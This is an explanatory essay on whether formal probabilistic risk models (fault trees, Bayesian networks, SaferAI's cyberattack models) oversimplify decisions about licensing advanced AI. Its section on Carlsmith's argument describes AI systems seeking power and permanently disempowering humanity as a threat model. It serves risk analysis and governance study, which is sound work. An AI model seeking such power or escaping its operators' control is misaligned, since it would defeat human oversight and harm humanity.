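# Whether formal probabilistic models oversimplify governance decisions about advanced AI

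## What the models are and what the objection says

A causal risk model is a set of linked events leading from a hazard to a harm, with a probability on each link. Nuclear engineers have used such models since the 1970s to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. More recently, a small group of researchers has begun to build them for advanced AI, covering hazards such as an attacker using a language model to break into computer networks, or a system escaping its operators' control. The researchers offer their results to the regulators and developers who decide whether a system may go into use. Critics object that an AI catastrophe would depend on politics, organisations and values as much as on technical failures, and that a diagram with numbers leaves most of that out.

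A hypothetical regulator must decide whether to license a developer's new AI system now or delay its release by a year. A delay would give outside testers time to look for ways around the system's safeguards. It would also postpone any benefits of the system, and a rival might meanwhile release something similar with less care. Some of the regulator's staff want to build a causal risk model of the two options. Others think the model would leave out what worries them most, such as whether the developer's managers will listen to their own safety team in the week before launch.

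### How the models work

The staff who favour a model might start with three events, or nodes, and two arrows:

`Serious misuse attempted → Serious harm ← Safeguards fail`

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes "serious harm" at the top, lists the combinations of lower-level failures that would cause it, and joins them with AND and OR gates. Here one AND gate is enough, because harm needs both an attempt and a failed safeguard. If the two are independent, the probability of harm is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that the safeguard fails. An event tree works forwards from the attempt. It splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard holds and one where it fails, and ends in a set of outcomes, each with its own probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first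 large-scale use of both techniques to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. "Serious harm" has two direct causes, so it needs a table of four rows: attempt and failure, attempt only, failure only, neither. Write $A$ for the attempt, $S$ for safeguard failure and $H$ for harm. As long as no arrow joins $A$ and $S$, the network gives

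$$P(H) = \sum_{a,s} P(H \mid a,s)\,P(a)\,P(s),$$

where the sum runs over the four rows. The fault tree is the special case in which the first row holds a one and the other three hold zeros. In the network an attack that gets past the safeguards can still fizzle out, and harm can come about without any attempt at all. The network also takes in evidence. If testers break the safeguards, the analyst raises $P(S)$ by Bayes' rule and the probability of harm moves with it.

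Each added yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows in a variable's probability table, so a variable with ten such direct causes needs 1,024 rows. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent feedback, such as an attack that prompts better safeguards, which then deter the next attacker.

None of this yet tells the regulator what to do. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the choices available and for the value of outcomes. The staff would add a node for "release now or delay", with arrows into the attempt and the safeguards, and a node for how good or bad each result would be. Suppose $p_{now}$ and $p_{delay}$ are the probabilities of harm under the two options, $L$ is the loss if the harm occurs, and $C$ is the cost of waiting a year. A regulator who goes by average outcomes should then delay when

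$$(p_{now} - p_{delay}) \times L > C.$$

The three-node diagram helps only with the bracket on the left. $L$ and $C$ have to come from somewhere else.

The probabilities in the bracket are hard to estimate because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Jackson and colleagues regard capability tests as signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely anyone is to use it. Modellers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. The specialists usually give ranges. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the probability of harm, and repeats this thousands of times to give the regulator a spread of results. The spread reflects doubt about the inputs but not structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the diagram has the right variables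 and arrows.

### From maps of arguments to networks

One line of this work began with researchers who wanted to know why they disagreed. *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents a diagram of contested hypotheses, such as whether the first human-level AI would act like a single agent pursuing a goal, or whether its abilities would arrive in a sudden jump. The diagram has no probabilities, only arrows from these hypotheses to ways things might go wrong and to research approaches that would make sense if they did.

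One reader objected in the comments that it dealt almost wholly with the technical side. It left out misuse, and it left out non-technical questions that bear on accidents too, such as whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. One of the two authors agreed that this was "a real crux" and said that the choice of scope had been partly a matter of personal interest. He added that they had not designed the diagram to guide what people should work on. (It was not wholly technical. One box, on gradual failure, did mention economic incentives that might outweigh the warning signs.)

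The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project extended the diagram. David Manheim introduced the project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as an attempt to map the main disagreements and then convert the map into software that could hold probability estimates. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a much larger map, with parts on the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast its abilities might grow, whether safety research would help, and how humans might lose control. The team called the early version preliminary and asked readers to correct it.

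An arrow on that map meant that learning about one thing should shift the estimate of another, whether or not the first caused the second. For example, a falling barometer should raise the estimated chance of a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent one. A regulator wants to know what happens if she intervenes, so she needs arrows that represent causation.

MTAIR at first only planned its quantitative stage, but by 2023 the project had a working model. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a probabilistic version of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Experts disagreed widely, one saying 15% where another says 80%, so the team added a second layer of uncertainty to represent the spread of opinion. They acknowledged that predictions in this field rest partly on abstract arguments that nobody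 can test today, and that these arguments often start from incompatible frameworks. The organiser of a later workshop on the model reported that the focus on power-seeking systems left out slower catastrophes, in which technology and society change quickly and nobody in particular is to blame.

Building the MTAIR models took a great deal of labour. In his master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate much of it with language models. In his system, AMTAIR, a language model first turns a written argument into a nested outline of claims, which a person can check before the model adds probabilities. Software then builds the Bayesian network. Meyer ran the system on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it took minutes of computation instead of weeks of work, though he calls the extraction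 imperfect and the validation preliminary.

He also acknowledges that the system can lose part of an argument. In his discussion chapter, he gives the example of a one-sentence argument that alignment might be feasible but that economic incentives to neglect safety make technical solutions insufficient on their own. The system might record one claim about feasibility and another about incentives, but miss the connection between them. In the thesis's conclusion, he concedes that institutions, culture and politics shape AI development in ways that causal models "struggle to capture fully".

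### The objection in three claims

The modelers have already granted part of their critics' objection. How much this matters depends on which of three claims the critic is making.

One claim is that the models omit important causes. Modellers include technical steps because these are the easiest to quantify, but leave out commercial pressure, bad management and a distracted regulator. These omitted causes may also affect several nodes in the model at once. For example, a race to launch first could weaken the safeguards and, by widening access, also make an attempt at serious misuse more likely. Safeguard failures and misuse attempts would then tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both happening.

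The admissions by Cottier and Shah and by Meyer are good evidence that organisational and political causes are missing from the models, but weak evidence that including them would change a decision. The evidence for that claim would be stronger if a modeller added these causes and the recommendation switched from release to delay, or if investigations of real incidents kept finding the decisive cause outside the diagram. If the recommendation stays the same when modellers add these causes across plausible ranges, the claim is much weaker for that decision.

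Meyer replies that a network's omissions are at least visible, whereas those in an expert's intuition are hidden. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to decide by intuition, but a weaker one to a critic who prefers a careful written argument, which can also state what it leaves out. Meyer also says that early results show formal models outperforming intuitive reasoning, but the same chapter leaves empirical validation to future work, so this claim deserves little weight.

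The second claim is that modellers discard the reasons behind the numbers. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a related complaint about forecasts of human extinction from AI.) Suppose two experts give the hypothetical regulator the same probability that the safeguards will fail. One has found a specific flaw that the developer could fix in a few months. The other thinks that safeguards of this type never hold for long. Only the first expert's reason favours a delay, yet the table shows the same figure for both. A modeller could recover the difference by asking each expert for a second probability, assuming a year's delay. But she has to know to ask, and the experts' reasons are what would prompt her. MTAIR's extra layer of uncertainty does not solve this, because it records how much the experts disagree but not why.

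Meyer defends the models by arguing that experts who say "likely" already have a rough probability in mind, and that writing it down exposes it to challenge. A written probability does seem easier to dispute than a vague word, but people still need to know the experts' reasons to dispute it. The objection that the models leave out reasons officials need would gain support if officials who saw the experts' reasoning chose differently from officials who saw only the probabilities. It would lose support if the two groups chose alike, or if modellers kept the reasons attached to each estimate and officials consulted them.

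The third claim is that the output takes over decisions that belong to politics. This can happen when someone chooses values for $L$ and $C$. No amount of data about attackers can settle how bad the harm would be compared with a year of lost benefits, or whether gains to one group can make up for losses to another. If an analyst picks these values and the regulator's board sees only the final figure, the analyst has made a political choice that nobody appointed her to make. Even when the values are public, the figure may influence the board, because members can cite it to defend a decision that follows it but have to justify one that doesn't.

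Supporting evidence would be records of officials citing a model as having settled a contested question, or of value inputs that nobody outside the modelling team examined. The MTAIR team describe a case that points the other way. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades over how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. The team report that a decision model moved the discussion onto specific assumptions and objectives, that 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan, and that California's legislature passed it into law. The example is encouraging, but it comes from people who advocate the method, and the parties took part directly in a dispute over a practical problem with physical options. Meyer hopes that layered displays will let non-specialists take part in a similar way, but he leaves the study of how organisations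 use such models to later research.

### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has made a general argument about expert advice on technologies such as genetically modified crops, and it supports parts of all three claims. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) sorts states of knowledge by how confident people are about the probabilities and about the possible outcomes.

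| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes contested or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Under risk, in this narrow sense, an analyst can multiply each outcome's probability by its magnitude and look for the best option. Under uncertainty, people know which outcomes they are worried about but have no firm basis for assigning probabilities to them. Ambiguity is disagreement over what the outcomes are or what counts as harm. It can persist after the event, because people may agree on what a released AI system did and still dispute whether it was harmful. Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. The hypothetical regulator probably faces all four.

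Stirling objects that advisers treat all four conditions as risk. In an earlier article, *Keep It Complex* (2010), he points to 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields for this kind of comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one study would have thought the matter settled. This is strong evidence against relying on a single model, and there is far less data on AI than on energy.

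He would still allow calculation, but under uncertainty, he writes, it "can only serve, not drive, assessments", and he recommends trying out different assumptions and scenarios. He thinks advice should set out several reasonable interpretations, along with the assumptions and values each depends on. One of his examples is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons, and still sets an interest rate.

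Stirling acknowledges that the scheme is limited because the four conditions describe how people regard their knowledge, which is partly subjective. A modeller can treat the probability of safeguard failure as a matter of risk while a critic treats it as a matter of uncertainty, and they cannot use the table to settle who is right.

### The modellers' case

The fullest recent statement of the other side is the 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. It responds to new laws and voluntary commitments that call on developers to assess catastrophic risks but largely don't specify how. The paper aims to give researchers a structured list of open questions and policymakers enough background to help answer them. It does not propose a complete model or settle any of the questions.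 It covers catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control.

The case for numbers rests mostly on what regulators cannot do without them. Capability tests do not measure how likely or how large a harm would be. Written scenarios describe how a harm might come about, but a regulator cannot easily use them to compare two dangers, to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or to say when a risk has become intolerable. Jackson and colleagues want to combine scenarios with numbers, much as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI define risk modelling as scenario building tied to estimates of likelihood and severity. Jackson's group also claims that drawing the diagram is useful whatever the final figure, because it makes people state their assumptions and shows where evidence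 is lacking. Several of the group have built such models, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising, and their list of unsolved problems is more telling because it counts against their own work.

Some items on the list bear directly on the claim about missing causes. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption the paper calls rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Accounting for these correlations is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have forty-five. Most models are also static, with defenders who do not adapt and attackers who do not change tactics. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, many estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a regulator compare safeguards, but it is a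 poor basis for declaring a system safe enough to release.

Adding detail may not solve the problem, since workshop participants worried that more detailed models built on thin data would give a false sense of accuracy. They leaned towards keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, which is closer to Stirling's advice than one might expect from the dispute between modellers and critics. But they could not offer a way to check any of the models against the events that matter most. Flood models can be checked against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that this modelling is meant to help prevent have not happened.

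## Choosing the question and drawing the causal steps

Before the regulator's staff draw any arrows, they have to decide what the model should estimate. To decide whether to grant this licence, the regulator needs to know how much waiting a year would change the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is the bracket $(p_{now} - p_{delay})$ in her decision rule. Most people would ask how likely a catastrophe is overall. The answer might help a government decide how much attention the subject deserves, but it would not tell her whether to grant the licence. A catastrophe could be quite likely while the licence makes almost no difference to it, because several other developers are about to release similar systems. It could also be very unlikely, with most of the remaining danger coming from this release.

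Estimating how much a decision changes risk requires a baseline, and for advanced AI the baseline is hard to define. An engineer who wants to know how much good sprinklers do can look at fires in buildings without them. Nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI systems released without safeguards, testers or concerned officials, so modellers have to imagine the "risk without mitigation". Cyberattacks offer a partial substitute, because there are records from the years before criminals had useful AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that loss of control offers no such substitute. It can't happen without an AI system, so there are no earlier records to use. Even for cyberattacks, a world without AI is the wrong comparison for a licensing decision, because refusing one licence leaves every other AI system in place.

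### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument that MTAIR and Meyer each converted into a network addresses the broad question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans. These systems would also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The misalignment that concerns him occurs when faults in a system's objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

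He divided the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
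| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His reasons are more useful to a regulator than the numbers. He puts the third premise at only 40%, partly because a developer needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. For the fourth premise to hold, people must have already seen smaller accidents and failed to respond adequately. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

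Carlsmith treated these estimates as tentative. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his Effective Altruism Forum post about the argument, he said that trying low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. The figures in the table therefore record what one careful person thought in 2021.

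Even if Carlsmith's 5% were reliable, it would be awkward to use in a licensing decision, because it is a forecast that already includes the precautions he expects people to take. He lowers his probability for the third premise because he thinks regulation, liability and public anger will make firms careful, and for the fourth because he expects early accidents to alarm people. An official who took 5% as the risk without regulation, and then subtracted the benefit of a new licensing scheme, could count the same caution twice. Carlsmith says he isn't addressing which interventions would lower the risk.

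The separate premises are more helpful because they show where a policy would act. A year's delay for testing wouldn't affect whether powerful systems are possible, but it might make a faulty one less likely to look safe enough to deploy. The multiplication doesn't show which premise to work on, though, because halving any one of the six probabilities and leaving the others alone halves the total. The regulator would need to know what it would take to halve each one. She would also want to know which probabilities changed in 2022, but the note gives only the new total. A higher chance of powerful systems arriving by 2070 calls for a different policy than a lower chance of aligning them.

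### Whether long chains push the answer down

A common complaint about arguments like Carlsmith's is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave the complaint its name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, even chances at the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

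Yudkowsky's main diagnosis was that Silver had multiplied the wrong probabilities. A candidate who has already won five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the outset, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than it first seemed. (Silver may still have been right to start with a low figure, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows.) For three events the correct rule is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B),$$

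where the vertical bar means "given that". The rule extends to any number of steps, and it holds whether or not the events influence each other.

Carlsmith can reply that he followed the rule, since he defined each premise as conditional on the ones before it. This makes the mathematics correct, but it is still unclear whether anyone can imagine those conditions well enough to estimate the probabilities. To estimate the fifth premise, he has to picture a world that has built these systems, found them hard to align, released them anyway and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. If he relies on his everyday sense of how well governments cope, his figure will be too low. Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If six steps each deserve 80%, the total is 26%, but someone who assigns 70% to each will get 12%.

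He raised the problem himself and noted two others. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. The conclusion can also be true even if some of the premises are false. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he knew the earlier answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A more informative test would be to give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another, and compare their totals.

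On the forum, one reader found it odd to be 95% sure that no such disaster would happen, and suspected the method. Carlsmith answered that 5% might be too low or too high, and that failing to break an argument into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Another commenter, drawing on forecasting experience, thought that breaking a question up usually helps, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A familiar mistake that also leads to overestimates is to conclude that a chain of independent events is likely because each event is likely, without multiplying their probabilities. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a post on Tim van Gelder's website, links Yudkowsky's complaint to research on this mistake.

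The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the modeller writes as a chain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that Carlsmith's breakdown is about avoiding catastrophe, when it could have been about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires a technical solution, its adoption by every leading developer, and its continued success as systems improve, multiplying those three probabilities will make safety look improbable. People who disagree about Carlsmith's total may really be disagreeing about what happens if nobody does anything remarkable.

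Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning altogether. That seems too strong, because a direct guess has the same drawback that Meyer pointed out in intuition, which is that its omissions are hidden. Still, the objection is a reason to distrust a low total that comes from many moderate probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate later moved in the direction the objectors expected, though he didn't say that the objection was the reason. One forum commenter suggested reasoning directly about any cause that drives several steps, such as how hard and how competently people are trying.

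### Nine models of cyberattacks

The SaferAI team avoids some of these difficulties by asking a much narrower question. In December 2025 it published its general method together with a trial on computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the trial's nine causal risk models, each for one type of attacker, target and attack. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a government's hackers stealing secrets. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

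The method has six steps.

1. The team chooses the scenarios. Its categories of attacker, target and attack allow 560 combinations, so it keeps those that are common in past records, realistic, and likely to become easier or more frequent with AI.
2. It breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success divides further into tactics, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it. These come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods.
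3. It estimates every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, using incident reports and data from security firms and the police. A specialist reviews each model.
4. For each factor it picks a measurable sign of what an AI system can do. In the trial these were scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair.
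5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage, which the team measures in dollars.

Written as a formula, the expected damage in a year is

$$N \times r \times P(\text{success}) \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $r$ the attempts each one makes, and $D$ the damage per success. The chance of success is a chain like Carlsmith's. If $s_i$ means that tactic $i$ succeeds and $B$ is the benchmark score, then

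$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B).$$

Each expert judges a tactic on the assumption that the previous one worked. In the model, a failure anywhere ends the attack, so an attacker who reaches the fifth tactic must have managed the first four. The multiple-stage objection also applies here, because an expert may not fully take in what those earlier successes imply. But security specialists can draw on real attacks that got that far, while nobody has seen a world in which Carlsmith's first four premises are true.

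The estimated damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with no useful AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose the most for phishing by amateurs. It rose further with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the rise across the scenarios, so AI seemed to help some attackers mainly to do more and others mainly to do it better. In the ransomware models, many more attackers targeted small companies, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed.

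The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the explanation was that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. Some of the fall may also reflect the ranges a language model gave for its estimates. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies, and a language model simulating several experts estimated it for the other eight. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI. When a few very costly attacks pull an average up, trimming those extremes lowers the average, even if the most likely value stays the same.

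Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should worry about first. That seems about right for the seven increases, but it may put too much trust in the comparisons between scenarios, since most of the figures came from the simulated experts.

### What the cyber models leave out

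The team is open about its shortcuts, and some of them bear directly on the claim that formal models omit important causes. The plainest is the missing leak term, a probability that the harm occurs by a route the model does not show. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by tricking an employee, with a 30% chance of success, or through a flaw in its website, with a 20% chance. (These figures are invented.) If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

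$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.8) = 0.44.$$

If a third route exists, such as buying a stolen password, and works 10% of the time, the true figure is about 50%. The modeller could allow for such routes by adding a leak term $\ell$, which changes the formula to $1 - (1-\ell)(0.7 \times 0.8)$. Murray and colleagues set $\ell$ to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they haven't included every possible route.

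More detail can make the problem worse. An expert asked the broad question "will the attackers get in?" can draw on all she knows about break-ins, including methods nobody has listed. If the modeller instead asks about two named methods and combines the answers, the estimate omits what she knows about the others. But detail also shows which step a defender should strengthen and lets the modeller match each step to a benchmark. The team therefore stops dividing a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes. A modeller who divides further should increase the leak term.

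The models also allow for only some of the ways in which factors depend on each other. When an attack becomes more likely to succeed, for example, one would expect more criminals to try it, but the team doesn't model that link. If $N$ and the chance of success $p$ vary together, then

$$E[Np] = E[N]\,E[p] + \mathrm{Cov}(N,p),$$

where $E$ means the average and the last term is positive when the two rise together. Leaving that term out makes the expected damage too low. A modeller can represent some such links by adding a shared cause to the diagram, such as the attacker's skill.

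Another shortcut is to favour scenarios based on attacks that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues argue that unfamiliar attacks will probably be a small part of the total over the next twelve months, which is a fair assumption for a yearly estimate of cybercrime. The assumption is much weaker for a licensing decision, because a released system may stay in use for longer than a year and new kinds of attack are one of the main reasons to worry about it. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody yet attempts. If no amateurs now try to sabotage uranium plants, the starting number of attackers is zero, and an estimate that AI will triple the number still gives zero. Someone has to estimate the absolute number instead, with no past cases to guide them.

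The omissions discussed so far mostly make the estimates too low, but others make them too high. The team assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a freely available model. It also leaves out most of what defenders might do in response, including with their own AI. Jackson and colleagues warned that incomplete sets of scenarios tend to give lower bounds, but these nine estimates could be too high or too low, and the team cannot yet tell which. The assumption about safeguards is a particular problem for the hypothetical regulator, because she would delay the release to let testers improve the safeguards, and the cyber models assume that the safeguards have already failed. Murray and colleagues say that a further factor for access could be added to their formula, and she would have to add it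 before the models could inform her choice.

The SaferAI team expects its method to work for loss of control, biological weapons and harmful manipulation, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. It does not claim that the method covers diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. An accumulative catastrophe, which builds up from many smaller harms, might have no such actor, sequence or measurable harm. For example, automated fraud could make people trust banks less, fabricated news could make them trust elections less, and the weakened institutions could then handle the next shock badly. There is no obvious first event whose frequency an expert could estimate, and each harm changes how well society copes with the next.

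A modeller could still represent part of this by giving trust in institutions a separate node for each year, with each year's value affecting the next, which avoids a loop in the diagram. So SaferAI's models leave out accumulative harm because of the method its team chose, and other formal models could include some of it. But those models would need many more probabilities, most of them based on even weaker evidence than the cyber estimates.

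If the regulator asks only how much this one licence changes the risk, slow harms may look negligible every time. Suppose each of fifty releases independently adds a 0.1% chance of serious harm (another invented figure). That risk would not seem to justify delaying any single release by a year, yet the chance of harm from at least one of the fifty is nearly 5%. If the harms made each other worse, the total could be higher. A regulator who worries about accumulation should compare rules, such as "license every system of this kind" and "delay every system of this kind", as well as individual decisions.

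### A leak term in the regulator's model

The staff now replace their first sketch with a chain for the option of releasing the system immediately:

`Capability present → Safeguards fail → Outside response fails → Serious harm`

All of the staff's figures are invented. They put a probability of 0.5 on the system being capable of giving real help with a serious attack. If it is, they think there is a 0.1 chance that its safeguards fail to withhold that help. If those fail too, there is a 0.1 chance that nobody outside the company, from the victim's security staff to the police, stops the attack in time. For simplicity they assume that someone will make the attempt. The risk is then

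$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.005,$$

or 0.5%.

A colleague points out that serious harm could come about in other ways. An employee might steal the system, for instance, or a customer might connect it to equipment that nobody tested it with. The staff add an independent leak term of 0.5%, also invented, and the risk becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)(1 - 0.005) = 0.009975,$$

or about 1.0%. The routes they forgot now contribute as much as the one they drew. They can't check the 0.5%, because if they knew all the missing routes they would draw them. But leaving the term out also amounts to choosing a value, namely zero, and zero is the one value that everybody in the room believes to be wrong.

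Carlsmith's six premises also don't cover every possible power-seeking catastrophe. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. In his report, Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to account for such cases. On the forum he was less definite, saying he didn't think the main scenarios of this kind made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, twice what the six premises give.

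A leak term covers missing routes, but the analysis might also be wrong in other ways. The staff could have misunderstood how the safeguards work, drawn an arrow the wrong way or made a mistake in the arithmetic. Write $A$ for "the analysis is sound" and $H$ for serious harm. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The model gives only $P(H \mid A)$, the probability of serious harm if the analysis is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff see a 5% chance that their analysis is unsound, and that serious harm would then have a probability of 10%. With the original estimate of 0.5%, the overall risk is $0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05$, which is also about 1.0%. If the model had instead given a risk of one in a million, the overall risk would still be about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. An extremely small figure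 from a model is believable only if the people who built it can show that they are very unlikely to have made a serious mistake, which they would struggle to do for AI.

How much this matters depends on what the regulator does with the result. A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and harm beyond which someone must take a specified action. US aviation guidance, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If the law forbade releases above a risk threshold set somewhere between 0.5% and 1.0%, whether this system could go on sale would depend only on the leak term. The objection that the model omits important causes could then change the outcome.

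The regulator's actual choice is between releasing now and waiting a year. Suppose the same missing routes are open under both options, with the same leak $\ell$. The difference in risk is then

$$[1 - (1-p_{now})(1-\ell)] - [1 - (1-p_{delay})(1-\ell)] = (p_{now} - p_{delay})(1 - \ell).$$

With $\ell$ at 0.5%, the difference shrinks by one two-hundredth, which is far too little to matter given the uncertainty about everything else, so the option that looked safer still does. A critic who shows only that the model has missed something, without showing that it matters more under one option, has given the regulator little reason to change her mind about the delay.

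Underestimating probabilities throughout the chain has a different effect from missing a route. If the staff failed to imagine the later steps properly, and the true risk under each option is three times what they calculated, the difference between the options is also three times as large. Delay is still the safer option if it was before, but its benefit may now outweigh the drawbacks of waiting when previously it didn't. The multiple-stage objection can therefore change a decision even when it applies equally to both options.

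The staff also have to ask whether the routes to harm they left out add the same risk under delay as under release. If the regulator delays the licence, customers might turn to a rival's system with weaker safeguards, and that route would add more risk under delay. The extra risk counts in full toward the difference between the two options. If it were larger than the benefit of the extra testing, the delay would raise the overall risk, and the staff could not tell this from the three steps they have drawn.

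## Adding organisations to the model

The staff's three-step chain doesn't model the people involved. It gives the safeguards a 0.1 chance of failing, but doesn't show how long the engineers had to build them, whether anybody warned that they were weak, or whose job it was to act on the warning. Many people who study accidents think these questions matter most. In their view, a component-by-component model covers only the last stage of an accident, and the causes go back years, to deadlines, to warnings that managers got used to, and sometimes to a task that two departments each thought was the other's job.

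NASA's Space Shuttle is a good test of this view. It flew 135 missions and lost two crews, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. Sociologists have used the Shuttle to show what risk models miss, and modellers have used it to show that a model can include management.

### Managers, engineers and the O-rings

Challenger broke up after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implies that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

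Estimates for the main engines varied in the same way. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre thought an engine failure would end about 1 mission in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. A safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The Shuttle's eventual record was about one loss in 68 flights, much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

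The managers' confidence affected how they read warnings. Gas had eaten into O-rings on earlier flights, although the designers had never meant the rings to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and calling the bridge safe. Standards for the engines slipped too. US aviation officials count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but when the Shuttle's blades cracked, NASA came to count only broken blades as failures.

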